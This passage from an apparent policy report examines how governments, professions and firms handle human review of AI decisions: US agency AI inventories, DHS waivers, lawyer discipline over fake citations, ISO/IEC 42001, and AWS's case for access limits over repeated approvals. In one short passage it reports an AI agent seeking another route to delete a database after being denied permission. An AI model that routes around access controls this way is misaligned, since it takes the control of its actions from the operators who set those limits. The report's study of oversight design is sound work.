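|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | under 1% |
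| NASA | 425 | 1 | under 1% |

Some of this reflects the agencies' work. NASA says most of its AI is still in research. The figure for Health and Human Services is harder to explain because OMB presumes uses with significant effects on health and safety are high-impact. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* reports that all of the few uses the department had flagged for extra safeguards a year earlier had lost that status. One of them analyzed data on the parents and guardians of children separated from their families. The VA, by contrast, counts even a voice bot for its call centers as high-impact, according to Government Executive (2026).

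This variation is hard for the theory to explain, because the agencies answer to the same superior and use the same definition but apply it very differently. Conformity is much easier to see in what OMB can check from outside, such as whether an agency has a chief AI officer and an AI inventory, than in how agencies classify their own uses of AI, which OMB leaves to them.

### How review can remove the duty to review

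Much of the disagreement concerns the words "principal basis". If an official makes the final decision, an agency can argue that the AI's output was only one input. Agencies reported 110 uses that were presumed high-impact but that they had determined were not. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings report, said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that many agencies gave the "principal basis" argument as their reason, and she called the definition extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, said it can be "really hard to tell" whether a system is a principal basis. It would be easier to establish whether the system is part of the decision process at all.

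In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for the federal civil service, issued a memo to agencies concluding that AI used to evaluate applicants is generally not high-impact. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (Alder, 2026) reports OPM's reasoning that the AI's output is generally not a principal basis for a decision when an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result. OPM added that having a person present is not enough, because the official's own review has to supply the justification for the decision.

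That description of human oversight is demanding, and an agency that followed it would have better review than many banks. But once the tool is no longer high-impact, the agency does not have to test it, assess its impact or report on safeguards, so it produces less evidence of whether the review was independent. New York City's hiring law has the same weakness.

OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, defended the memo as a correction for "overly cautious" agencies that treated all hiring AI as high-impact. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool that summarizes and recommends candidates can strongly affect who gets the job. Both points can be true. The high-impact label does not prohibit a tool, so whether to apply it depends on whether the benefits of the safeguards justify the burden.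 The memo as reported contains no estimate of either, and its critics offered none.

### Shared wording in a small sample

Brookings and FedScoop describe five US examples in enough detail to compare. Two are groups of entries and three are single tools. The writers picked them because they looked odd, so they are not a representative sample.

- Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), marked uses as not high-impact when the output was not the "principal basis" for a decision.
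- Customs and Border Protection (CBP), also in DHS, marked similar uses as high-impact while noting that the output was not the "sole basis" for action.
- DHS downgraded a database that immigration officers search when screening visa applications, partly with facial recognition. It said the outputs were not a principal basis for any decision or action.
- Two offices in the Department of Justice listed what appears to be the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend. One classed it as high-impact and the other did not.
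- The Los Alamos entry states that the chief AI officer "has waived this minimum practice" and reported the waiver to OMB.

Most of the repeated phrases have a recognizable source. "Principal basis" comes from OMB's definition. "Sole basis" resembles DHS's own ban on relying solely on AI outputs for arrests, searches and denials of benefits. OMB probably wrote the sentence about the waiver, because that sentence answers a multiple-choice question in OMB's template.

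The shared wording is thus good evidence of which rule or form an official had in front of them, but weak evidence of how anyone uses the output. ICE and CBP officers may rely on their tools to the same extent despite the different labels, and two offices that both wrote "not a principal basis" may rely on theirs to very different extents. None of the five descriptions includes an override rate, which would help distinguish these cases.

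Inventory entries can also change while the practice stays the same. When DHS updated its inventory in July 2026, CBP downgraded an identity tool for travelers without explanation and removed from its entry the safeguards it had reported, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*. The safeguards may still exist. ICE moved a license plate reader, in operation since September 2025, back to pilot status and deleted its safeguard fields, all of which had read "in-progress". It also disclosed that a translation tool it had listed as pre-deployment had been in use since June 2025.

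Templates limit what agencies can write, and central guidance gives them arguments to use. In the next inventory, agencies will probably use OPM's argument to classify many hiring tools. Auditors also put pressure on agencies. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the Small Business Administration had reported no high-impact uses, and that its inspector general told it to set up an AI governance board and classify such uses better.

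Shared suppliers can have a similar effect. Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72% of the deployed uses for which the 2025 inventory says how the use was developed. Agencies that buy the same product can start from the same vendor description, so their entries might match even if no agency copied another.

### The British and Dutch registers

The United Kingdom asks public bodies about human oversight more directly than the United States does. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for describing the algorithmic tools that public bodies use. OECD OPSI, a public-sector innovation body, lists the wider decision-making process and human oversight as one of the template's categories. A British department therefore has a place to explain what its staff do with a tool's output, while an American agency picks an answer about a fail-safe. We expect nearly every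 British record to mention a person, partly because the template has a heading for human oversight.

British data protection law gives departments another reason to mention human review. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London Councils, explains that human review helps determine whether a decision counts as "solely automated" and is therefore subject to separate rules. Human review is also itself a compliance task. A sentence about it in a department's record can both describe a safeguard for citizens and support the department's legal position.

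The standard began as a voluntary scheme, and in February 2024 the government announced that it would become mandatory for central departments. Ministerial backing alone did not get departments to submit records. Elena Hess-Rheingans, who was responsible for getting departments to adopt the standard, told the Open Government Partnership that agreement in a meeting doesn't mean teams will immediately submit records, so her team drew up an engagement plan. Departments' dependence on one superior seems to have led them to agree to the standard faster than they complied with it.

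The Dutch government opened its national Algorithm Register in December 2022. The register also has a field for human intervention, but it covers many municipalities as well as national bodies. Municipalities often buy similar software for similar tasks, so their descriptions might well match even without a central order. In both countries, statements that an official makes the final decision are self-reported.

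### When a new administration rewrites the order

US agencies kept most of their risk labels for AI uses after the change of government. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those flagged as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 175, or about 85%, kept an equivalent label under Trump. Another 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, and eight uses gained the label for the first time. For more than half of the uses that lost the label, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

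Most of the labels therefore survived, at least among uses that kept the same name. It is less clear how much the new definition contributed to the losses. Brookings contrasts Trump's "principal basis" test with an earlier one covering AI that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes. FedScoop describes the two definitions as relatively similar and says that both depended on whether the AI was a principal basis. If FedScoop is right, some agencies may have begun to read the same phrase differently.

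A department's internal rules can change later than the central memo. DHS rewrote its AI directive in September 2026. The previous version, from January 2025, required human oversight for AI that affects rights or safety and for AI used in significant or final agency decisions. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the new version requires it only for high-impact uses. A DHS office that decides its tool is not a principal basis for any decision is now exempt from the directive's oversight requirement as well as OMB's safeguards.

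The new directive also lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on particular uses. Wilkinson (2026), in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, reports that this provision alarms experts. The officer must document the reasons and cannot waive law or government-wide policy, so OMB's safeguards for high-impact AI still apply. Waivers most threaten the protections that DHS adopted beyond what OMB or the law requires. The directive still bans relying solely on AI for an arrest, but the chief AI officer can now waive that ban wherever no other law or policy imposes the same limit.

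## Professions, standards and compliance staff

Laws that require "appropriate" oversight leave organizations to decide what is appropriate. In most organizations, the decision falls to a lawyer, a risk manager, a doctor or an engineer, who learned what proper checking looks like before taking the job. DiMaggio and Powell called this normative pressure. Universities and professional associations teach one account of good practice, exams test it, and employers hire the people who passed. A compliance officer who moves from one bank to another takes her approval form with her. DiMaggio and Powell also described hiring as a filter, because employers that recruit from the same schools and rivals end up with almost interchangeable managers.

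Professional duties often fall on the individual rather than the employer. A bank that ignores the AI Act may eventually be fined, but a lawyer who files a brief without reading it can lose the right to practise, even if her firm approved of how quickly she worked. She therefore has a personal reason to check, which a bank clerk without a professional licence does not have.

### Lawyers

In July 2024, the American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary association of US lawyers, issued Formal Opinion 512, which applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. UNC Law Library's *ABA Formal Opinion 512* lists competence, confidentiality, candor toward courts and supervision among the opinion's main themes. To be competent, a lawyer must understand what a tool can and cannot do and check its output as much as the tool and task require. Managing lawyers must set clear policies on AI and make reasonable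 efforts to ensure that their staff follow them. Lawyers who bill by the hour may charge for time spent reviewing an AI draft, so a law firm can earn money from human review, which is only an expense for most employers.

The ABA cannot discipline anyone. State courts and bars license lawyers, and they have begun to punish those who did not check:

- In California, the State Bar Court found in February 2026 that a Los Angeles lawyer "recklessly and with gross negligence failed to perform legal services with competence". Konnath (2026), in *Calif. Atty Agrees To Discipline From State Bar Over AI Errors*, reports that the lawyer's appellate briefs were full of invented quotations from cases.
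- In April the state bar charged two more lawyers and settled with a third, according to California Courts' *Two Attorneys Face Disciplinary Charges, Third Agrees to License Suspension* (2026).
- A tribunal in Ontario suspended a lawyer for six months. Three of the four cases she had cited did not exist, as Law Society of Ireland's *Canadian lawyer ‘misled court on AI use’* (2026) recounts.
- Georgia's Supreme Court barred a prosecutor from practising before it for six months over false citations in a murder case, according to ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use*.

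Other courts have stopped short of suspension. Nebraska's Supreme Court referred a lawyer to the state's disciplinary counsel, according to Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* (2026). A Michigan appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay damages and expenses, according to Bloomberg Law's *Michigan Attorney’s AI Use Results in Sanctions by Appeals Court* (2026). This court sanction does not affect his licence.

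So lawyers' duty to check is more than ceremonial, at least for citations, which a judge can look up in minutes. If a lawyer accepts a weak argument from an AI system or misses a better one, there is no fictitious case for anyone to find. The penalties also reflect more than the failure to check. The Ontario lawyer had misled the court and her regulator. Law360's *Calif. Bar Touts Crackdown On Alleged Atty AI Misuse* reports that a Californian lawyer with no earlier discipline in 14 years received a one-year suspension, stayed after 30 days, for a single filing. The bar court counted it against her that she had been "not forthcoming to the court".

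In each of these cases the authorities pursued the lawyer who filed the document. Opinion 512 also places duties on the managers who set workloads and policies, but these cases do not test those duties. The Ontario lawyer practised alone and had no manager.

### Doctors

Medicine has the same division between bodies that advise and bodies that punish. The American Medical Association, which speaks for doctors but does not license them, adopted principles on AI in 2023. Under these principles, a person should intervene at defined points in clinical decisions that AI influences, and the physician's judgment should come in earlier when the potential for harm is greater. The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline US doctors, issued guidance in April 2024 that holds the doctor responsible for using AI. It also says that a doctor who follows an AI recommendation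 should be able to give a reason for doing so other than the recommendation itself. Britain's General Medical Council likewise holds doctors responsible for the decisions they make when using AI.

The two American bodies differ on liability. The AMA wants it to fall on whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and prevent harm, which will often be the developer, while the boards' guidance puts more of it on the doctor. As an association of doctors, the AMA would naturally prefer that they keep the final judgment without bearing all the liability, but it also has a fair point, because a doctor can't inspect how a hospital's software was trained.

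Boards could discipline a doctor for accepting an AI output without thinking, but there seems to be no well-known case of this. Perhaps doctors check carefully, but it is also hard to catch one who doesn't. A tumour that both the software and the doctor missed may be found a year later, and the patient's file may not record what the software recommended. Patients make many of the complaints that boards investigate, and a patient who doesn't know AI was involved cannot complain about it.

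### What a standard asks for and what a certificate attests

No comparable licence exists for reviewing AI decisions in lending or hiring. Firms there can turn to technical standards. The best known is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, published in December 2023. A joint committee of national delegations wrote it, and the experts in such delegations typically work for companies, consultancies, universities and governments.

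ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for a management system, the policies, roles and routines an organization uses to run its AI work. The organization must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself, and have top management review the results. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organization must justify leaving any out. Human oversight appears mainly in the accompanying guidance, which mentions reviewers with the authority to override a system as one measure to consider.

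Independent certification bodies, not ISO, issue the certificates. The applicant pays the auditor and proposes which part of its business the certificate will cover. A certificate attests that the management system in that part meets the standard, but not that a particular AI system is safe or that its reviewers ever change a decision. The standard sets no required override rate, so a bank whose reviewers never overrode the system could still be certified if it had assigned the role, assessed the risk and audited the process. A good auditor might ask why there were no overrides.

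The European standards will carry more legal weight. In 2023 the European Commission asked two European standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the AI Act, including on human oversight, and their Joint Technical Committee 21 took on the work. Once the Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard gains a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities presume that its system meets the requirements of the Act that the standard covers.

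Complying with ISO/IEC 42001 gives no such presumption. That standard starts from the organization's own objectives, while the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights, so the European committee set out to write its own standard for quality management. Committee experts therefore decide much of what Article 14 leaves open, such as how to show that a person can really override a system. Large software companies can more easily pay someone to take part in years of drafting than trade unions can.

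### AI governance as an occupation

Organizations need staff to run these procedures, and that work has become an occupation. In IAPP's 2025 report on the profession, 77% of the organizations surveyed were working on AI governance, and the share was close to 90% among those that used AI. IAPP sells a credential for the field, Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional, which it launched in 2024.

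The figures are probably too high, because an association of governance professionals hears mostly from organizations that employ such people, and it earns money from training them. "Working on AI governance" also covers anything from a full department to a privacy lawyer who spends one afternoon a month on it. Many respondents in *From Obligation to Specification* reported spending a few hours a month on such work, which suggests that small part-time roles are common.

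*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) is based on interviews between February and July 2023 with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight US technology companies. Most were engineers, product or project managers, or researchers. At first, what the ethics staff could achieve depended on personal contacts and on product teams that happened to care. One interviewee recalled "banging on virtual doors" to get teams to attend a voluntary review. Some companies later required the review before release, with several checkpoints and named approvers, and attached it to the privacy and security reviews that teams already expected.

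The required step did not bring much authority. At a company with well-defined AI ethics guidelines and release procedures, an applied scientist who joined a high-priority launch three months before release was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." Ethics staff could measure problems without much resistance because measuring required little of the product team, but a remedy might delay the launch. They had the most success when they presented a problem as a matter of regulation or product quality. Problems that were neither rarely got priority. The "minimum viable ethics" of the title refers to this narrow scope.

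Ahlawat and colleagues describe the result as decoupling, and most of their evidence supports that. But interviewees also said that senior leaders read the documentation closely and flagged data that looked cherry-picked, and formal release reviews strengthened the ethics staff in negotiations. Several interviewees did not want a veto, because they thought product managers were the right people to weigh ethics against cost and usefulness. The study also left out legal and policy teams, who may have more power to stop a launch, and it covers the review of products before release, not of individual decisions afterwards. Still, a reviewer of loan decisions who can comment but not refuse is in much the same position as the applied scientist.

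### When a procedure becomes evidence of compliance

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied an earlier occupation with the same problem. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but said little about what an employer had to do to comply. Personnel managers and lawyers filled the gap with written policies, equal-opportunity offices and internal grievance procedures. In *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (1999), Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger traced how the grievance procedures spread. Personnel professionals recommended them as protection against lawsuits, although courts had so far given that claim little support. Employers adopted them anyway, and judges gradually came to see them as a sign of fair treatment. In 1998 the Supreme Court allowed employers a defence to some harassment claims if they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the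 employee had unreasonably failed to use the procedures provided. The procedures now gave employers some of the legal protection that the professionals had claimed for them, partly because so many employers had adopted them.

Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", meaning that the law's content comes from the organizations it regulates. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), she and her colleagues tested the idea on more than 1,000 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges increasingly inferred that an employer had complied from the mere presence of such structures. They did so most when plaintiffs had little clout and when the case depended on features of the organization that a judge could not observe directly.

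The first steps of this process fit AI oversight well. The AI Act is vague about what counts as enough human review, and compliance staff, consultants and standards bodies are filling the gap with committees, sign-off forms and certificates. Something similar has already happened in privacy law. Ahlawat and colleagues cite the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who found that extensive documentation and a focus on procedure over results left privacy protection weak. The parallel is close because many of the same people, and the same professional association, have moved from privacy into AI governance.

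The last step, in which courts accept the procedure as proof, has hardly begun. No court can rule on a lender's duties under Article 26 before they apply in December 2027, and some early signs suggest that courts may not accept the procedure. In its ruling on credit scores, the EU court looked beyond the person who formally made the decision. A Californian lawyer could not excuse false citations by pointing to an office policy on checking them.

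Legislators may defer to companies' compliance practices before any judge does, whereas American personnel managers waited decades for comparable protection. The European presumption of conformity does so explicitly. Texas's general AI law, in force since January 2026, offers a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through internal review while substantially following a recognized risk management framework.

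AI also differs from a grievance procedure because software can record every recommendation and every human response. A judge who can see that a reviewer accepted 10,000 recommendations in a row has less need to rely on the reviewer's job title as evidence of oversight. By Edelman's findings, judges are likely to defer most when an organization keeps no such record, which gives a cautious legal department another reason not to create one.

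### Whose job is it?

Professions also stand to gain from human review. Andrew Abbott argued in *The System of Professions* (1988) that professions compete for "jurisdiction", their accepted control over a kind of problem, and that new technology reopens disputes over where one profession's jurisdiction ends and another's begins. The California Medical Association's sponsorship of SB 1120 can be read as a defense of physicians' jurisdiction. IAPP has a similar interest, since every new AI governance post creates a possible customer for its credential.

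Professions that benefit from human oversight can still be right to call for it. A doctor who has seen software refuse treatment to a patient who needed it is well placed to object, even if doctors will be paid for the extra reviews. A profession's motives are easier to judge from the measures it accepts against its own interests. The bar does this when it suspends members who file briefs they have not read. Publishing how often reviewers override the software would go against most reviewers' interests, so a profession that asked for this would be more credible.

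Security engineers compete with compliance staff for responsibility over AI oversight. Compliance staff tend to see an AI agent (a system that carries out a series of actions on its own) as a source of decisions that need an approver, while many engineers see it as a user whose access needs limiting. Human approval is still the conventional advice for some work. Oreskovic (2026), in *How to run a company*, calls a human in the loop "the typical recommendation" for certain jobs. ISACA (2026), an association for IT audit and governance professionals, published a blog post asking with some alarm whether the human was "even in the loop anymore". A blog post is weak evidence of a profession's views, and nobody seems to have surveyed compliance staff and engineers on the same question.

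### The engineers' case against repeated approval

Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, put the engineers' case to The Register in 2026, arguing that people who repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions get worse at reviewing them. According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, he compared these reviewers to emergency room nurses, who respond to every alarm on the first day but become less disciplined after weeks of false alarms, until someone misses a real emergency. He said reviewers' work is similarly good at first, then passable, and "pretty quickly" poor.

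Brandwine's colleagues at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, made the same argument in *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, a summary of advice they sent to the US standards agency NIST. It warns that if every action needs approval, approving becomes a reflex and liability shifts to people "who have been placed in a position to fail". The Next Web reports that IBM calls this "liability laundering".

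Amazon would replace most approvals with limits and records:

- Controls outside the AI model fix which tools and data an agent can reach, so that a manipulated or mistaken model cannot talk its way past them.
- Each agent has its own identity, and the log shows that it acted on behalf of a named person. Brandwine calls this "accountability end to end": if an agent's script causes an outage, the person who deployed the agent answers for it.
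- A person still makes the final decision on high-consequence actions, such as payments or changes to important data.
- Staff record what the agent recommended, what the reviewer decided and what happened next. If the results stay good, AWS would move that type of operation to review afterwards and then perhaps to full autonomy, with the option of going back.

This keeps the norm of human authority but changes what people have to do. Somebody is still accountable for the outcome, though they may never have seen the action. In Mint's *Amazon offers trustworthy AI agents with humans in charge*, AWS's Marc Brooker called it keeping humans "on the loop", meaning that managers define in advance what agents may do. Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a 'kill switch'* reports that Garman, AWS's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that an agent should have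 at most the permissions of the person operating it. Public authorities accept part of this approach. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends recording each agent's actions and naming somebody responsible for the agent, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026).

Abbott's point applies here too, because AWS sells the tools that enforce such limits. Madelein van der Hout, a Forrester analyst, told Observer that when one provider supplies the infrastructure, the agent software and the security controls, customers still need ways to test whether the controls work.

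Limiting an agent's access also has weaknesses. Brandwine described an agent that set out to delete a database in order to upgrade it and, when told that it lacked permission, looked for another way to do so. Ben Hanson of Zenity, a company that sells security for agents, argued in SC Media's *Black Hat* (2026) that privilege is a single control, while an agent's freedom to act depends on many, including context and intent.

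Amazon also still uses human approval. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that after the company lost orders in an outage, it added reviews by senior engineers for code changes made with AI. Amazon said an engineer caused the outage by following bad advice that an AI agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The extra reviews are compatible with requiring approval only for high-consequence actions, but a busy software company makes many code changes, so the reviewers could face the same problem as Brandwine's nurses.

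Security specialists also disagree among themselves about human oversight. At the RSAC security conference in March 2026, Francis deSouza of Google Cloud called a human in the loop "just too slow" for many defences against AI attacks, and PayPal's security chief said his company already operated without one in some high-confidence cases. IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026) also quotes David Boda of Nationwide Building Society, a British mortgage lender, who would not let an AI agent lead his defences today. Erez Yalon of the security company Checkmarx thought most organizations were far too immature to remove people. Whether to keep a human in the loop may depend on the employer as much as on the profession.

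Randall Degges of Snyk, a software security company, told IT Brew that organizations could settle such cases by having a person judge the AI's logged decisions and removing the person as agreement nears 100%. This works if the reviewer judges the decisions independently. A reviewer who approves by reflex also agrees nearly 100% of the time, so careless review would also appear to justify removing the person. AWS partly avoids this by also recording what happened afterwards. That helps when an agent changes a database, because mistakes soon show, but much less when it refuses loans, because a refused loan has no outcome to record. Limiting the agent's permissions doesn't solve that problem, since an agent allowed to refuse loans can refuse the wrong people without exceeding its permissions.

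## Copying other firms

An employer may hear from compliance officers that a person should approve each AI decision, and from engineers that repeated approval makes people careless. The employer can settle the matter by looking at what other employers do. This pressure to copy, called mimetic pressure, should be strong, since few firms know how many errors their reviewers catch. Whether firms end up with more or less review depends on which firms they copy and what they notice about them.

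### Three kinds of imitation

In *Modes of Interorganizational Imitation*, Haunschild and Miner (1997) distinguished three kinds of imitation. In frequency imitation, a firm does what many others do. In trait imitation, it copies firms with particular characteristics, usually large or successful ones. In outcome imitation, it copies what seems to have worked for others and avoids what seems to have failed.

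A company that buys another often hires an investment bank to advise it. The study examined which bank each buyer chose in 539 acquisitions between 1988 and 1993. It measured outcomes by the premium, the amount a buyer pays above the target's market value. A buyer that learned from outcomes would favor banks whose earlier clients had paid low premiums.

All three kinds of imitation occurred independently. Outcome imitation occurred only when the results were extreme enough to stand out. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Corporations Learn from Each Other* (1997) reports that buyers more often chose banks with a record of low premiums, but sometimes still chose banks with a record of high premiums. Haunschild attributed this to those banks' prominence and success.

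Buyers were more likely to copy what many other firms did when they were uncertain, for example about what the target was worth. The effect of uncertainty on outcome imitation is less clear. According to the business school's account, uncertainty weakens companies' ability to learn from others' results, but the published paper reports that it strengthened some outcome imitation.

A later study, *Intra- and Inter-organizational Imitative Behavior*, used the same three kinds of imitation to examine how Japanese firms entered foreign markets. Later entrants tended to follow the pattern of earlier ones, but firms also repeated their own past choices. A bank that has sent loans to a credit committee for decades may, out of the same habit, have a person approve its AI system's decisions, whatever its rivals do.

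For human review, frequency imitation predicts that firms will keep an approver only as long as they believe most other firms have one. They have to go by belief because they cannot see how their rivals check their AI, whereas they can easily find out which bank advised on a deal. Managers rely on surveys, consultants and articles instead. In TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, for instance, an executive at the networking company Extreme Networks says 57% of IT leaders expect to take people out of the loop within a year, citing "recent research" that he does not name. If enough managers believe such a figure, some may remove reviewers because of it, and others may follow them.

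In trait imitation, organizations copy what admired firms do. *Follow the leader (or not)* cites earlier research in which large size, high status and strong performance made a firm's actions more attractive to copy. Large technology companies have all three traits, but their practices developed around software, where a bad change often causes a visible fault. A lender that copies those practices gets no comparable warning when its system refuses a good applicant.

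Outcome imitation probably discourages human review most of the time. Every firm can see what a reviewer costs, but other firms usually don't notice the errors a reviewer stops. Public disasters are much easier to see, so we expect firms to reduce review gradually while nothing goes wrong and to restore it quickly after a widely reported failure.

### Using AI, cutting jobs and removing review

Firms can copy three different changes, and reports about AI often treat them as one. A bank uses more AI if software drafts its loan decisions and its 80 loan officers still approve them all. It employs fewer people if only 50 officers now approve them. It removes human review if loans go out without an officer's approval, even if it keeps all 80 officers to sell mortgages. Evidence that a firm has made one change is not evidence that it has made another. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight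 stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 developers and other technology workers by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The survey found that use of AI agents at work had risen sharply in a year, but most organizations still limited the agents' autonomy.

The "AI-first" memos that chief executives have published since 2025 mainly concern AI use and jobs. In April 2025, Tobi Lütke of the e-commerce company Shopify told his staff that teams asking for more people must first show why AI could not do the work. Luis von Ahn of the language-learning company Duolingo published a similar memo about three weeks later. He announced that the company would stop hiring freelancers for tasks AI could automate, as Exame's *Sete empresas que apostaram muito na IA e tiveram que voltar atrás* (2026) recounts. After an immediate backlash on social media, he said the technology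 was meant to speed up work, not replace employees.

The similar memos look like imitation, but both executives also had access to the same new AI models and had investors asking about them. Neither executive told staff in the memo to stop checking AI output, though von Ahn wrote that Duolingo would accept occasional small losses of quality for speed, which could encourage people to check less. A firm that copied either memo would change how it hires but might not change who approves its software or lessons.

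Technology companies also publish the share of their code that AI writes. In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, and that engineers then reviewed and accepted it. Other companies have since published higher figures. A firm that copied what Pichai described would keep its reviewers and give them more code to read, which could make their reviews worse. The published shares don't measure how well code is reviewed, or how much goes into use unread. Some of the companies that publish them also sell AI coding tools, so high figures help advertise their products.

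### What Klarna cut and what it brought back

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets online shoppers pay in installments, has been an example both for and against automation. In February 2024 it introduced a customer service assistant based on OpenAI's technology. According to Lenta.ru's *Бекон в мороженом, ругань с ботами и $100 млрд убытка*, Klarna reported that in its first month the assistant held 2.3 million conversations in 35 languages and did the work of 700 full-time agents. The company froze hiring, and its workforce shrank by 22% to 3,500 as people left.

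In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost when organizing customer service and that quality had fallen. Customers had complained that answers were soulless and that they couldn't reach a person. Klarna began hiring human agents again and promised that customers would always be able to talk to someone. The AI assistant still handles two-thirds of inquiries.

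Klarna therefore kept using AI and only partly reversed its hiring policy. Its human agents had mostly answered customers themselves, and neither Lenta.ru nor Exame describes them approving the assistant's replies, before or after the change. Klarna restored something closer to an appeal, because customers unhappy with the software can ask for a person. Exame uses the story to illustrate the value of a "human in the loop", but a firm that copied Klarna's current arrangement would let AI answer most customers without anyone's approval.

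Klarna could announce after a month how much work its assistant had done, but more than a year passed before it publicly admitted that quality had suffered. A rival that copied what seemed to be working in 2024 would have made the same cut without knowing about the drop in quality or Klarna's later correction.

Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, reversed itself much faster. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 of its roughly 2,400 call center staff because a voice bot had taken over much of their work. Employees said that calls had increased, and the finance workers' union took the case to a labor tribunal. The bank apologized in August and offered the jobs back. Lenta.ru also reports that the bank had been hiring for similar roles in India, so the planned cuts may be poor evidence of what AI had replaced. The union's pressure explains the reversal better than imitation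 does.

Such retreats may be common. University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports a survey of 2,527 senior decision-makers by Sinch, which sells communications software. In that survey, 74% of enterprises had withdrawn or shut down a customer-facing agent after launch. The share was 81% among those with the most mature governance, perhaps because they were better at noticing problems. But shutting down one agent doesn't mean people have started reviewing the others. ITPro describes the trend as pruning, with firms dropping weak projects while moving other agents into regular use.

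### VentureBeat's surveys

In June, July and August 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat surveyed people at companies that use or test AI agents. One question was whether an agent could put a change to code or systems into production (the live systems that a company and its customers rely on) if the change had passed automated tests but no person had checked it.

VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) covers the June survey of 157 respondents, all from organizations with at least 100 employees. About a third already allowed such changes for low-risk agents, and another third were working toward allowing them within a year. Only 5% fully trusted automated testing, and half had released an agent or AI feature that passed its tests and then failed a customer.

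*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that, among respondents whose organizations deploy autonomous agents, the share allowing agents to make production changes without review, or building toward it, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%. The July sample size was 108, according to Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026).

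| | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 157 | 108 | 140 |
| Allow or are building toward unreviewed changes, among organizations that deploy agents | – | 75% | 56% |
| Expect to keep human approval, among organizations that deploy agents | – | 20% | 42% |
| Allow or are building toward unreviewed changes, among all respondents | 66% | – | 47% |
| Rule out unreviewed changes, among all respondents | 22% | – | 35% |

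The June figures cover everyone who answered, so they aren't directly comparable with July's 75%. But 12% of June respondents did not allow unreviewed changes, were not building toward them, and had not ruled them out. If all of them came from organizations without autonomous agents, excluding them would make the June share 75% too. So August probably doesn't look low just because July was unusually high.

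In August, 32% of the group deploying agents already allowed some unreviewed changes, and 24% were working toward allowing them. The 56% therefore includes plans as well as current practice, which is limited to low-risk agents or changes. The question was also about software, so the answers don't show whether anyone checks an AI system's decisions about loans or job applicants.

The respondents were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, and each month's group was different. Plumb checked one difference, the proportion of final decision-makers on AI purchases, which rose from 44% in July to 53% in August. Among those decision-makers alone, the share also fell, from 88% to 61%, though these figures come from fewer than 50 people in July and about 75 in August. She concludes that the change is not just a result of the different mix, but warns that it may not hold for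 the wider market and that the data do not establish its cause.

Random error alone is unlikely to explain the 19-point fall. About 118 of the August respondents worked at organizations with agents. If about 90 of the July respondents did too, and both groups were random samples, the margin of error on the fall would be about 13 points. But the samples were not random, and another result suggests that the two groups differed. The share using OpenAI's own testing tools rose from 31% to 59% in a month. Companies rarely adopt new tools that fast, so the August survey may have reached more of OpenAI's customers.

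Spending plans barely changed either. Asked which reliability investment would grow most over the next year, 31% of respondents picked human review in July and 30% in August. If twice as many companies now intend to keep an approver, one would expect more of them to plan to spend on human review. They may already have enough reviewers, or expect the same people to approve more changes.

### The July incidents

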